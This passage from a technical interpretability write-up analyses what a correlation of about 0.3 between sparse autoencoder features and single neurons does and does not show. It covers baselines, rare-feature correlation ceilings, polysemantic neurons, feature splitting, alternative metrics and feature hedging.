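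They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons. To do this, they multiplied $V$, the table of a layer's activations with one row per neuron, by a square matrix $R$ of independent Gaussian numbers. Each row of $RV$ is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. Because the space has so many dimensions, this is approximately a random rotation. They then repeated the search among the mixtures, and the highest correlation is the rotation baseline.

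The mixtures are computed from the neurons' activity on the same text, so the baseline accounts for correlation due to related tokens and low effective dimension. Unlike the neurons, the mixtures are not aligned with the neuron axes. If neurons match features no better than mixtures do, the axes have no special role in the match.

The excess correlation is the best match among neurons minus the best match among mixtures, averaged over the four other models. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and an average baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.55. About 1.3% of the neurons (1,253 of 98,304) had an excess above 0.5, the threshold Gurnee and colleagues used to count a neuron as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The study plots the distributions of the baseline correlations but doesn't report an average,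 so there is no single number to compare with 0.3.

The matches were consistent across the four other models. On average, a neuron's correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar. Many of the universal neurons were also easy to interpret, such as neurons for single letters of the alphabet or for medical text. Gurnee and colleagues had expected universal neurons to be interpretable because, if each model assigns unrelated features to neurons more or less at random, two models will rarely assign the same combination of features to one neuron. A neuron with a close match in another model therefore probably represents only one feature.

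Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same baseline to five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons with an excess above 0.5 rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000. The choice of threshold affected the share more than this additional training did. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons had an excess above 0.4, and 2.41% had one above 0.6. As Gurnee's team had noted, there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and this also applies to the 0.3 that Templeton's team chose for features in Sonnet.

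Both studies compare neurons in one model with neurons in another, so they don't give a baseline for comparing a feature with the neurons of its own model. The same method could provide one. It would involve replacing the neurons in each layer below the SAE with random mixtures of them and repeating the search for each feature. If the best mixture also had a correlation near 0.3, a best match of 0.3 with a neuron would be no evidence of a special relation between the feature and that neuron. If the best mixture reached only 0.05, the same match would be evidence of such a relation. The published account of the Sonnet search includes no such baseline.

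Random mixing removes sparsity as well as the neuron axes, and this weakness in the baseline would matter more for features than it did for neurons. A sum of thousands of neurons is rarely close to zero, and its values are roughly Gaussian even if many of the neurons are inactive most of the time. A rarely active feature can't correlate strongly with such a mixture. Its correlation with a neuron might exceed the rotation baseline just because some neurons are also rarely active and overlap with it a little.

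The same problem complicates the results for neurons. Gurnee's team found that universal neurons are active less often than others, and that their values before the nonlinearity have heavy tails, while other neurons' values are close to Gaussian. They took this as a sign that each universal neuron responds to one specific thing. That is plausible, but the baseline would also tend to favour sparse neurons, so some of the universal neurons' excess correlation may come from sparsity alone.

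### Shifting a feature to other documents

A second control preserves the feature's sparsity. It pairs the feature's activations on each document, in their original order, with the neurons' activations on a different document of the same length. The feature is still active as often, as strongly and in the same bursts, and the neurons' activations are unchanged, but the two no longer come from the same text. Repeating the full search with many different pairings shows how high the best correlation can get by chance for a feature with this pattern of activity.

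Statisticians use a similar method for time series. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a test for two series whose neighbouring values are related. The test shifts one series by up to $N$ steps in either direction and compares the real association with those at every shift. With $N = 99$ there are 199 values, including the real one, which must be among the five highest to be significant at the 5% level. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats this as a special case of a permutation test, which compares the real data with reordered copies. The shift test uses only reorderings that preserve the dependence between neighbouring values.

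Shuffling individual tokens would be simpler, but it would break up the bursts and make the chance level look too low. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) reports that when observations depend on each other, the false positive rate of an ordinary permutation test can be "shockingly different" from the intended one, even with unlimited data. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) measures this failure by shuffling single samples of unrelated random walks.

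The pairing of documents also matters because some neurons' activity depends on a token's position in the text, as Gurnee's team found. If the new pairs of documents start at the same point, the control counts any correlation that comes from position alone as chance. If the starting points differ, the control removes that correlation, and a feature could appear to match a neuron only because both respond to the beginning of a text.

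Shifting tests whether a correlation could be accidental, while rotation tests whether a single neuron matches the feature better than random mixtures of neurons do. With millions of tokens, the best match after shifting should be close to zero for all but the rarest features, so a correlation of 0.3 would easily exceed it. That would show that the feature and the neuron respond to some of the same text, but a random mixture of neurons could pass the same test, so the rotation baseline is usually harder to beat. If a match beat both baselines, neither accident nor shared activity would explain it, although sparsity might still account for part of the gap between neurons and mixtures. Rotating the neurons and then applying a threshold, so that each mixture is active as rarely as a typical neuron, would reduce the effect of sparsity.

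### Yardsticks from the one-layer model

The correlations that Bricken and colleagues measured in the one-layer models give a sense of ordinary values. The median best match between the neurons of the two models was 0.46, more than 800 times the independent-noise benchmark of about 0.00055 for 512 neurons and 40 million tokens. But with this much data, nearly any two units that process the same text will exceed the benchmark, so exceeding it shows very little.

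Shared activity might account for much of the 0.46 correlation. With 512 candidates, the random-projection formula gives 0.46 if the effective dimension is about 60, which is within the range Jha and Reagen found in other small models. This is only a rough consistency check, because the two one-layer models also learned some of the same things, and nobody has published the effective dimension of their activity.

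The median best match for features was higher, at 0.72. The search for features had 4,096 candidates instead of 512, but by the same formula this would raise 0.46 only to about 0.53. So the features of the two models seem to resemble each other more than the neurons do.

A feature's correlation with a neuron can also be compared with its correlation with a test for its own concept. For the four features that Bricken's team tested in detail, the correlation with the test ranged from 0.38 for base64 to 0.80 for DNA. These values are below 1 partly because the tests are imperfect. The DNA test misses sequences that contain spaces, such as "TGG AGT", on which the feature is active. The features also miss some instances of their concepts. The model splits most Hebrew characters into two tokens, and a second feature is active on the first of these, which may explain some of the main Hebrew feature's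 misses.

The concept tests involve no search, so selection doesn't inflate their correlations as it does a best match. Compared with them, 0.3 is not negligible, since it is close to the 0.38 for base64. Some of the 18% of sampled Sonnet features with a best match above 0.3 may reach or exceed 0.38.

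## What a correlation of 0.3 means when features are rare and neurons are shared

A correlation of 0.3 between a feature and a neuron means that a linear prediction from the feature accounts for 9% of the variance in the neuron's activation, since that share is the square of the correlation. The other 91% comes from whatever else the neuron does, including its activity on the 99.97% of tokens where a typical SAE feature is inactive. So a low correlation can mean that the neuron hardly responds to the feature, or that it responds reliably but is also active on a lot of other text. Simple models with invented neurons show how much this other activity can lower the correlation.

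### A rare feature and a more active neuron

Suppose that a feature and a neuron are each either on or off. The feature is on for a share $p$ of tokens and the neuron for a larger share $q$, and the neuron is always on when the feature is. This is the closest relation that the two frequencies allow. Both are on for a share $p$ of tokens, so their covariance is $p - pq$, or $p(1-q)$. Their variances are $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the highest possible correlation:

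$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

In the one-layer model's training data, 0.13% of tokens are Arabic script. If a neuron were on for all of those tokens and for 5% of tokens overall (a figure chosen for illustration), its correlation with a perfect Arabic feature would be only 0.16. For the correlation to reach 0.3, the neuron could be on for at most 1.4% of tokens. In the smallest Sonnet SAE, the average feature is active on at most roughly 3 tokens in 10,000. For a feature active at that rate, a neuron that is on for all of the feature's tokens could be on for at most 0.33% of tokens overall and still have a correlation of 0.3.

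Geneticists face the same limit when they use the squared correlation to measure how often two gene variants occur together. *Windfalls and pitfalls* (Edge, Gorroochurn and Rosenberg, 2013) gives an example in which one pair of variants has a squared correlation of 1/40 and another has 1/4. Given how common the variants are, the first pair can reach at most 1/25 and the second at most 1/2, so the first is at 62.5% of its maximum and the second is at 50%. Researchers who look for the variant behind a disease by its correlation with a common marker can therefore easily miss a rare one.

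Dividing each correlation by its ceiling overcorrects, because every neuron that is on whenever the feature is on would then get a perfect score, even if it were on for 90% of all tokens.

It is more informative to treat the neuron as a detector for the feature. Its recall is the share of the feature's tokens on which the neuron is on, and its precision is the share of the neuron's active tokens on which the feature is on. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that as tokens with both units off come to outnumber the rest, the correlation approaches

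$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

In the Arabic example, recall is 1 and precision is 0.13/5, or 2.6%, which again gives 0.16. Ecologists had noticed this limit earlier, when comparing where two species occur. They wanted a measure that ignores places with neither species, so that adding swamps to the data would not affect a comparison of two meadow flowers. Bricken and colleagues similarly describe correlation as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity that also accounts for activation strength.

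At a correlation of 0.3, precision times recall is 0.09, which can be true of very different neurons. The feature could be a small part of what the neuron responds to, if the neuron is on for all of the feature's tokens and for about ten times as many others. Or the neuron could be on only for the feature, but for just 9% of its tokens.

Variation in a neuron's activation strength can lift a correlation above the ceiling for on/off units. If the neuron in the Arabic example fired twice as strongly on Arabic as on the other tokens in its 5%, the correlation would be 0.31 instead of 0.16, and if it fired three times as strongly, 0.44. Variation in the feature's own strength lowers the correlation. With an on/off neuron, a feature whose strengths when active have a standard deviation equal to their average has a correlation about 30% lower than an on/off feature would. The formula is therefore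 a guide to how much frequency matters, but the Sonnet search could have found correlations above the ceiling it gives.

### A rare feature and a noisy neuron

A neuron may also fluctuate on every token for reasons that have nothing to do with the feature. Suppose that these fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the feature, when it is on, raises the neuron's activation by $a$. The feature then contributes $a^2p(1-p)$ to the neuron's variance and everything else contributes 1, so

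$$r = \sqrt{\frac{a^2p(1-p)}{a^2p(1-p)+1}}$$

If a feature is active on 3 in 10,000 tokens and a neuron's activation is 5 standard deviations higher on those tokens, the correlation is only 0.09, yet the neuron is a good detector of the feature. In a million tokens, the feature is active on 300. If we count the neuron as on whenever it is more than 4 standard deviations above its usual average, it is on for about 252 of those 300 tokens and about 32 others, which gives a recall of 84% and a precision of 89%.

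The correlation is low because small fluctuations on the other 999,700 tokens make up more than 99% of the neuron's variance. If we remove them by replacing the neuron's activation with 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, its correlation with the feature rises from 0.09 to 0.86.

The table shows how strongly the result depends on the feature's frequency. Recall at the threshold of 4 is 84% in every row.

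| Feature frequency | Correlation for a rise of 5 | Precision at a threshold of 4 | Rise needed for a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.83 | over 99.9% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.45 | 99.6% | 3.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.16 | 96% | 10 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 89% | 18 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 44% | 57 |

Suppose a feature is active on 3 in 10,000 tokens, and the neuron's activation is 8 standard deviations higher on those tokens. A threshold on the neuron can then detect the feature with more than 99% precision and recall, but the correlation is only 0.14. A correlation of 0.3 would require a rise of 18 standard deviations, which makes detection essentially perfect. If the feature is instead active on a tenth of all tokens, a rise of one standard deviation is enough for a correlation of 0.3, and no threshold separates the feature's tokens well from the rest.

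A single cut-off of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret when features differ greatly in frequency. In one of the SAEs that Bricken's team trained, the frequencies of features other than the ultra-rare ones clustered around 1 in 100,000, and perhaps also near 1 in 1,000. A rise of 5 would give a correlation of 0.016 at the lower frequency and 0.16 at the higher one. If frequencies in Sonnet's SAE vary as much, the 18% of sampled features with a best match above 0.3 may simply include many of the more common ones. A plot of best-match correlation against feature frequency would show whether they do.

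The bell curve is a generous assumption, though. The correlation depends only on the variance of the neuron's other activity, while precision depends on how often that activity is large. If the other activity comes in bursts, because the neuron responds to other concepts, and exceeds the threshold on 1% of the tokens where the feature is off, then precision falls from 89% to about 2.5%, even though the variance, the recall and the correlation of 0.09 stay the same. Templeton and colleagues found that Sonnet's neurons typically activate in several unrelated contexts, so bursts are probably a more accurate assumption than a bell curve for most of them. A neuron with a low correlation can therefore still be a good detector, but the correlation gives no reason to expect that it is.

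The search can also miss a good detector by ranking a poor one above it. The on/off neuron described earlier, which is on for all of the feature's tokens and 3% of the others, has a correlation of 0.10 with the feature, slightly higher than the noisy neuron's 0.09. A search for the highest correlation would therefore return the on/off neuron, even though its precision is only about 1%. Templeton's team looked at the best-matching neurons and saw almost no resemblance to the features. This shows that those neurons were poor matches, but it is weaker evidence that no other neuron was a good one.

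### A neuron that several features share

Each feature that a polysemantic neuron responds to accounts for only part of the neuron's variance. Suppose that a neuron is on whenever any one of $k$ features is on, that each feature has frequency $p$, and that no two are ever on together. The neuron's frequency is then $kp$, and the formula for the ceiling gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-kp}{k(1-p)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

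The approximation holds when the neuron is off most of the time. If the features are independent instead of mutually exclusive, and the neuron adds their activations, $1/\sqrt{k}$ is exact. Each feature's correlation with the neuron would be 0.71 if two features shared it, 0.5 if four did and 0.1 if a hundred did. A correlation of 0.3 fits a neuron shared by about eleven equal features.

Mutual exclusion is realistic for a neuron such as 489 in the one-layer model, which responds to many languages, but equality isn't. In general, if feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and raises the neuron's activation by $a_i$, and all of the features are rare,

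$$r_i \approx \frac{a_i\sqrt{p_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 p_j}}$$

Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to two features, one with a frequency of 1% and the other with a frequency of 0.1%. Its correlation is 0.95 with the common feature and 0.30 with the rare one. A correlation of 0.3 can therefore come from a neuron with eleven equal functions or from one with only two. The Hebrew feature's correlation of 0.10 with neuron 489 means that Hebrew accounts for about 1% of that neuron's variance. The neuron may respond weakly to Hebrew, or it may respond as strongly as it does to other languages that are much more common in the data.

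None of these formulas includes the number of neurons that carry the feature. The table gives the best-match correlation for a feature under four arrangements, assuming that features sharing a neuron are equally common and equally strong.

| | Each neuron responds only to this feature | Each neuron responds to eleven features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron carries the feature | 1 | 0.3 |
| A thousand neurons carry the feature | 1 | 0.3 |

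A low best match could therefore mean that a feature is spread over many neurons, or equally that a single neuron responds to it and to ten other things. Telling these apart requires looking at several neurons together, for instance with a regression.

Sharing also limits how many features can match the same neuron. If features are uncorrelated with each other, their squared correlations with a neuron add up to at most 1, so at most eleven of them can have a correlation above 0.3 with it. The roughly 190,000 features above 0.3 that the Sonnet sample implies would then need at least 17,000 neurons. On Huben's assumptions about Sonnet's size, that is less than 1% of the neurons below the midpoint, compared with one in twelve if every feature matched a different neuron. The 18% figure is compatible with both, and the minimum could be even lower if features are correlated with each other.

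### Feature splitting

A feature's breadth depends partly on the size of the SAE. In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. If a neuron is identical to the broad feature, and the larger SAE splits that feature into $s$ equal parts, the neuron's correlation with each part is about $1/\sqrt{s}$. The calculation is the same as for a neuron shared by $s$ features.

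Templeton and colleagues describe a San Francisco feature in their 1-million-feature SAE that split into two features in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million SAE. Suppose Sonnet had a neuron identical to the original feature, and the later features divided that feature's activity equally. The neuron's correlation would be 1 with the feature in the smallest SAE, 0.71 with each feature in the middle one and 0.30 with each feature in the largest. By the 0.3 standard, a perfect match would become eleven borderline cases without any change in Sonnet.

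Bricken and colleagues found a similar split in the one-layer model. An SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64 strings, which seemed to be active on all of their tokens. The SAE with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. These divisions follow real differences in the text. For example, the model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token in base64 is never followed by another. The digit feature therefore gives digits much less weight as the next token.

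If the original base64 feature were split into three equal parts, a neuron identical to the original would have a correlation of 0.58 with each part. The team compared neuron 470 with the base64 feature for letters, which is one of the three parts, and found a correlation of 0.18. If the parts are equal and neuron 470 responds equally to all three, its correlation with the original feature would be about 0.31. By this rough estimate, the size of the SAE alone could explain the whole gap between 0.18 and 0.3.

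Splitting can go much further. One of the team's larger SAEs had more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. If a hundred features divided the occurrences of "the" equally, a neuron that was active on every "the" would have a correlation of about 0.1 with each feature.

In practice, features rarely split into equal parts. If a broad feature splits into parts that cover 70%, 20% and 10% of its tokens, their correlations with the neuron are 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. Most of the original feature's activity still has a close match, but the 82% figure counts features rather than activity, so the smallest part would count as much as the largest.

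Splitting features can also raise correlations. A neuron that is active only for Alcatraz might have a correlation of 0.3 with a broad San Francisco feature and nearly 1 with an Alcatraz feature in a larger SAE. Whether correlations rise or fall depends on whether the neurons are narrower or broader than the features. Sonnet's neurons mostly seem to be broader, so the correlation between a feature and its best-matching neuron would probably be lower in a larger SAE.

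Larger SAEs also add features for things that smaller ones miss. Templeton's team found a group of earthquake features in the two larger SAEs with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest one. They also found that an SAE has about a 50% chance of including a concept whose frequency is slightly below 1 divided by the number of live (not dead) features. About 35% of the features in the middle SAE and 65% in the largest were dead, leaving roughly 2.7 million and 12 million live features.

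All three SAEs had fewer than 300 active features per token, so the average live feature becomes rarer as the SAE grows. It is active on at most about 1 in 3,400 tokens in the smallest SAE, 1 in 9,000 in the middle one and 1 in 40,000 in the largest. If each feature raised some noisy neuron by 5 standard deviations, its correlation with that neuron at those frequencies would be 0.09, 0.05 and 0.025.

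Researchers don't yet know whether a larger SAE mostly splits features or mostly finds new ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing a fixed number of SAE features among the underlying features. If every underlying feature is simply on or off, one SAE feature is enough to rebuild it, and an SAE with $N$ features should learn the $N$ most common ones. But some underlying features may vary continuously in more than one dimension, like a position on a circle. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the SAE features divided it into arcs, and using more and shorter arcs kept lowering the loss slightly. If 24 SAE features covered the circle equally without overlapping, a neuron that was on for every point on the circle would have a correlation of only 0.2 with each.

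In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common underlying feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a continuous feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ SAE features cover it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the loss on common continuous features falls so slowly that assigning more SAE features to them eventually reduces the total loss more than learning rare features does. In a simulation with a single continuous feature, an SAE with 100 million features covered only 3 million underlying features.

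The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real models are unknown, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. One of their experiments suggests they may not. When the distance from the centre also varied, the SAEs didn't keep dividing the shape into smaller pieces, and additional features soon stopped helping.

### Alternatives to Pearson correlation

Other measures weigh the same activity differently. The table shows several of them for the two neurons compared earlier and an on/off feature with a frequency of 3 in 10,000.

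| Measure | Noisy neuron that rises by 5 | On/off neuron, also on for 3% of other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| AUC | 0.9998 | 0.985 |
| Precision | 89% (threshold of 4) | 1% |
| Recall | 84% (threshold of 4) | 100% |
| Mutual information, as a share of the uncertainty about the feature | 90% | 38% |

Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, replaces each activation with its position in the ordered list of all activations and then computes the Pearson correlation. This reduces the influence of extreme values, which is often an advantage but is a drawback for a rare feature. The extreme values are the neuron's response to the feature, and ranking gives a large gap between activations no more weight than a tiny gap among the other 99.97% of tokens. With an on/off feature and a neuron that never takes the same value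 twice, the rank correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, which is 0.03 here. Increasing the rise from 5 to 18 would leave the rank correlation at 0.03 but increase the Pearson correlation to 0.3.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a described concept matches a unit's activations, and found the same weakness. The researchers took the correct concept for each unit and either removed half of its labels at random or doubled their number by labelling random inputs. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Pearson correlation did so for more than 99% of units in both tests, while rank correlation did so for 64% in the first and 49% in the second. The researchers also used units with known functions to score each measure on how well it ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Pearson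 correlation came first, at 0.88, and rank correlation last, at 0.09.

These results support using Pearson correlation to rank candidates, but they don't establish what value counts as a strong match. The table shows that even the ranking can be wrong when it compares a noisy neuron with one that is cleanly on or off.

The AUC ranks the two neurons correctly but is close to 1 for both, because it doesn't depend on how far the feature's inactive tokens outnumber its active ones. Both versions of the AUC that Oikarinen and colleagues tried failed one of their two label tests. This is a reason for caution about the transcoder study, where the median AUC of the neuron features was at least 0.977. For a feature active on 3 in 10,000 tokens, an on/off neuron could have an AUC of 0.977 and a precision below 1%.

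Precision and recall bear most directly on whether a researcher could have found the feature by inspecting neurons. They separate the two neurons clearly, and they also show in which direction a match fails. Their disadvantage is that they need a threshold. For the noisy neuron, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 raises recall to 98% but cuts precision to 18%, while raising it to 5 gives a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve combines all thresholds into one number, and it passed both label tests. (Oikarinen's team use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction.)

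Mutual information measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces the uncertainty about whether the feature is on. The feature is so rare that this uncertainty is only 0.0039 bits per token, and the noisy neuron removes about 0.0036 bits of it. The measure doesn't assume a linear relation, so the noisy neuron scores high because its activation on the feature's tokens is far above its normal range. But estimating mutual information requires knowing how the neuron's activations are distributed on those tokens, which is difficult when there are few of them. A neuron that was off exactly when the feature was on would also get a perfect score.

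To trace how features split, Bricken's team used a measure that ignores most of the inactive tokens. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine similarity of the activations, which is like a correlation without subtracting the averages. They did this once over the tokens where the first feature is active and once over the tokens where the second is active, and kept the higher value. A broad on/off feature and one of its $s$ equal parts score 1 on this measure, although their correlation is only about $1/\sqrt{s}$. The measure is therefore useful for finding related features, but unsuitable for deciding whether a feature is just a neuron, because the on/off neuron with 1% precision would also score 1.

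Changing the sample instead of the measure doesn't solve the problem either. If the feature were active on half of the sampled tokens, the Pearson correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.93 for the noisy neuron and from 0.10 to 0.97 for the on/off neuron, so the on/off neuron would still score higher despite being the worse detector. Oikarinen's team tested a related shortcut, in which half of the sampled inputs are the ones that activate the unit most strongly. There, Pearson correlation failed the test with doubled labels, giving a lower score for only 60% of units.

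## Why a feature and a neuron come to correlate

Suppose the search returns a neuron whose correlation with a feature is 0.3. The neuron might produce the feature, help produce it, or respond to the same text without influencing the feature. SAE errors or a few tokens with extreme activations can also change the correlation. The correlation doesn't show which of these is responsible, but other measurements can.

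### A dedicated neuron

The simplest cause of a correlation is that the model uses one neuron for one underlying feature. The nonlinearity makes this convenient, because a dedicated neuron's threshold can remove weak interference from other underlying features by itself. If the model spreads the underlying feature over many neurons, each neuron applies its own threshold to its own mixture, and the resulting errors have to cancel out.

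An SAE should learn a single feature for a dedicated neuron, because one feature with a decoder direction along the neuron's output vector can reconstruct what the neuron writes with the smallest activity penalty. Several features with other directions could add up to the same vector, but the total length of their contributions would be greater, so the penalty would be higher.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives an example from arithmetic. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP block. In transcoders trained on that model, features that matched these neurons were the only ones with a strong effect on addition. Removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

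Even a neuron dedicated to a feature may have a correlation with it well below 1. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, even though the neuron counted as active only when it was among the 32 strongest in the layer. If the feature and neuron were each simply on or off, their correlation at that ratio could be at most 0.58.

One way to test for this cause is to retrain the SAE from a different random start. The neuron stays the same, so the new SAE should learn a feature for it again. The same study trained two SAEs on the output of an MLP block, where 4.39% of features matched a single neuron's output vector. Of these features, 83.4% had a close match in the second SAE, compared with 1.2% of the others.

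### Writing to the residual stream

A neuron can also be one of many that contribute to a feature. The residual stream is a sum, so we can work out how much each neuron contributes. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ its output vector. The SAE's input is then

$$x = x_{\text{other}} + \sum_j a_j w_j$$

where $x_{\text{other}}$ contains the token's starting vector, the outputs of the attention blocks and any constant terms. A feature with encoder direction $e$ and bias $b$ computes the following before its ReLU:

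$$z = e \cdot x + b = \sum_j (e \cdot w_j)\, a_j + e \cdot x_{\text{other}} + b$$

Neuron $j$ therefore contributes its activation times $c_j = e \cdot w_j$, the dot product of the encoder direction and the neuron's output vector. Let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, $\rho_{jk}$ the correlation between neurons $j$ and $k$, and $\sigma_z$ the standard deviation of $z$. If we treat $e \cdot x_{\text{other}}$ as one more contributor, the correlation between $z$ and neuron $k$ is

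$$r_k = \frac{c_k \sigma_k + \sum_{j \neq k} c_j \sigma_j \rho_{jk}}{\sigma_z}$$

The first term in the numerator is the neuron's own contribution, which is proportional to the dot product and to how much the neuron's activation varies. The sum comes from other contributors that are active at the same time.

If the contributors are uncorrelated, the sum is zero and $r_k^2$ is the neuron's share of the variance of $z$. A correlation of 0.3 then requires a 9% share, which is large when so many neurons write to the same stream. On Huben's assumptions about Sonnet's shape, the model has 192 neurons below the midpoint for each residual dimension. If their output vectors point in random directions and all neurons vary equally, together they contribute 192 times as much variance as one neuron whose output vector points exactly along $e$. That neuron's correlation with $z$ would be only 0.07. To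 reach 0.3, its activation would need a standard deviation about 4.4 times that of a typical neuron.

A neuron's correlation with $z$ can be higher when the neurons that contribute to $z$ tend to be active together. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to $z$ and nothing else does. If the neurons are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.10 with $z$. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, each neuron's correlation with $z$ rises to 0.33. Only 0.03 of that comes from the neuron's own contribution, and the rest comes from its correlation with the other 99.

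These are correlations with $z$, and the feature's ReLU can greatly raise or lower them. If $z$ and the neuron both follow bell curves, the factor of 0.05 calculated earlier for a feature active on 3 tokens in 10,000 applies, so a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.015. Suppose instead that the neuron is on for only 3 tokens in 10,000, and raises $z$ on those tokens by 20 standard deviations of everything else that contributes to $z$. Its correlation with $z$ is 0.33. If the feature's threshold is at 5 standard deviations, the ReLU removes nearly all the other activity, and the neuron's correlation with the feature is above 0.99. Strong best matches are therefore more likely to be neurons that are rarely but strongly active than neurons that contribute a little on every token.

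The direct test is ablation, in which researchers set the neuron's activation to zero or to its average, run the rest of the model, and check whether the feature's activation falls. If they hold all later blocks at their original outputs, setting the neuron's activation to zero lowers $z$ by exactly $c_k a_k$. If they let the later blocks respond, the change also includes indirect effects, such as an attention block carrying the neuron's signal to another token. Recording $z$ as well as the feature's activation helps, because a small fall in $z$ can switch off a feature that was barely above its threshold.

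### A shared cause

A feature and a neuron can correlate without either affecting the other, because both depend on something earlier in the model. The current token's identity is an obvious candidate for this shared cause. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that, in every model and layer tested, residual stream vectors had very high cosine similarity to vectors the model computes for single tokens on their own, and the current token's vector was often nearly the closest match. For example, a neuron in an early layer and a feature at the midpoint might both respond to the word "bank" because both read it from the token's starting vector. Their correlation could be high even if the neuron's output vector is at a right angle to the feature's encoder direction.

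A transcoder feature and a neuron in the same block both compute their activations from the block's input, so any match between them comes partly from that shared input. How well they match depends on whether they read the same direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined pairs in which the feature's decoder direction was close to the neuron's output vector. The median AUC was about 0.998 when the feature's encoder direction was also very close to the neuron's input direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.85), but only about 0.61, not far above guessing, when that similarity was 0.3 to 0.5.

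In an example from the same study, hundreds of neurons share a cause with one feature. The researchers wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and averaged each unit's activity at each character position in the line. For one feature in Gemma 3 4B, 462 neurons had averages that correlated with the feature's above 0.7, but none had matching weights. Averaging removes every influence except position, so the correlations over individual tokens would be lower.

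A shared topic can also make a feature and a neuron correlate when their concepts are otherwise unrelated. Suppose contracts make up 1% of all tokens, and a feature and a neuron are each active on 30% of the tokens in contracts, independently of each other, and never active elsewhere. Each is then active on 0.3% of all tokens, and they are active together on 0.09%. Their correlation is 0.30 over the whole dataset but zero within contracts.

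To test whether topic explains a correlation, researchers can recompute it within one kind of text where the feature is sometimes active. If the correlation disappears, topic explained it. If it remains, there may still be a narrower shared cause, such as a particular clause that appears in most contracts. Researchers can also compare only occurrences of the same token, which removes correlation due to token identity. Ablation is a more general test, because switching off a neuron that doesn't affect the feature leaves the feature unchanged, whatever the shared cause.

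### Errors of the SAE

Correlations between underlying features also affect what the SAE learns. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with only one feature on artificial data with two underlying features, A and B, both of strength 1 and with directions at right angles. A was active on a quarter of the samples. When B was active on a fifth of A's samples and never without A, the SAE's feature pointed mostly along A, but its component along B was about a quarter as large as its component along A.

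The SAE blends A and B because doing so lowers its reconstruction error. Suppose the encoder and decoder directions are equal and there are no bias terms. A feature that represents only A misses B on a fifth of its active samples, so its average squared error across all its active samples is 0.2. Tilting the feature a quarter of the way towards B makes it slightly worse when A is alone but much better when both are active, and the average error falls to about 0.15. Raising the activity penalty doesn't prevent the blending, because B never occurs without A and so the tilt doesn't make the feature active more often.

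Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They varied how the two underlying features were related:

| Relation between A and B | What the single SAE feature learned |
|---|---|
| Independent | A only |
| B occurs only with A | A plus some of B, whatever the activity penalty |
| B on 20% of samples with A and 10% without | A plus some of B at a low penalty, A only at a high one |
| B on 10% of samples with A and 20% without | A minus some of B, whatever the penalty |

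In the last two cases, where A and B were correlated but each could occur alone, an SAE with two features separated them correctly. But an SAE for a language model probably always has fewer features than there are underlying features. To look for hedging in language models, the researchers took SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 new features and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old feature had been hedging, it should lose the component that a new feature now represents. They found hedging at every size from 128 to 65,536 features, and far more of it at 4,096 and below. In one case they added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

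Too few active features per token can cause similar blending even when the SAE has enough features in total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data with 50 correlated underlying features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE allowed 11 active features learned all the underlying features correctly. With a limit of 5, every SAE feature was a blend. The blended SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had 4.88, so training favours blended features. In a smaller test with two active underlying features on average, an SAE that started at the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active features moved away from it during training.

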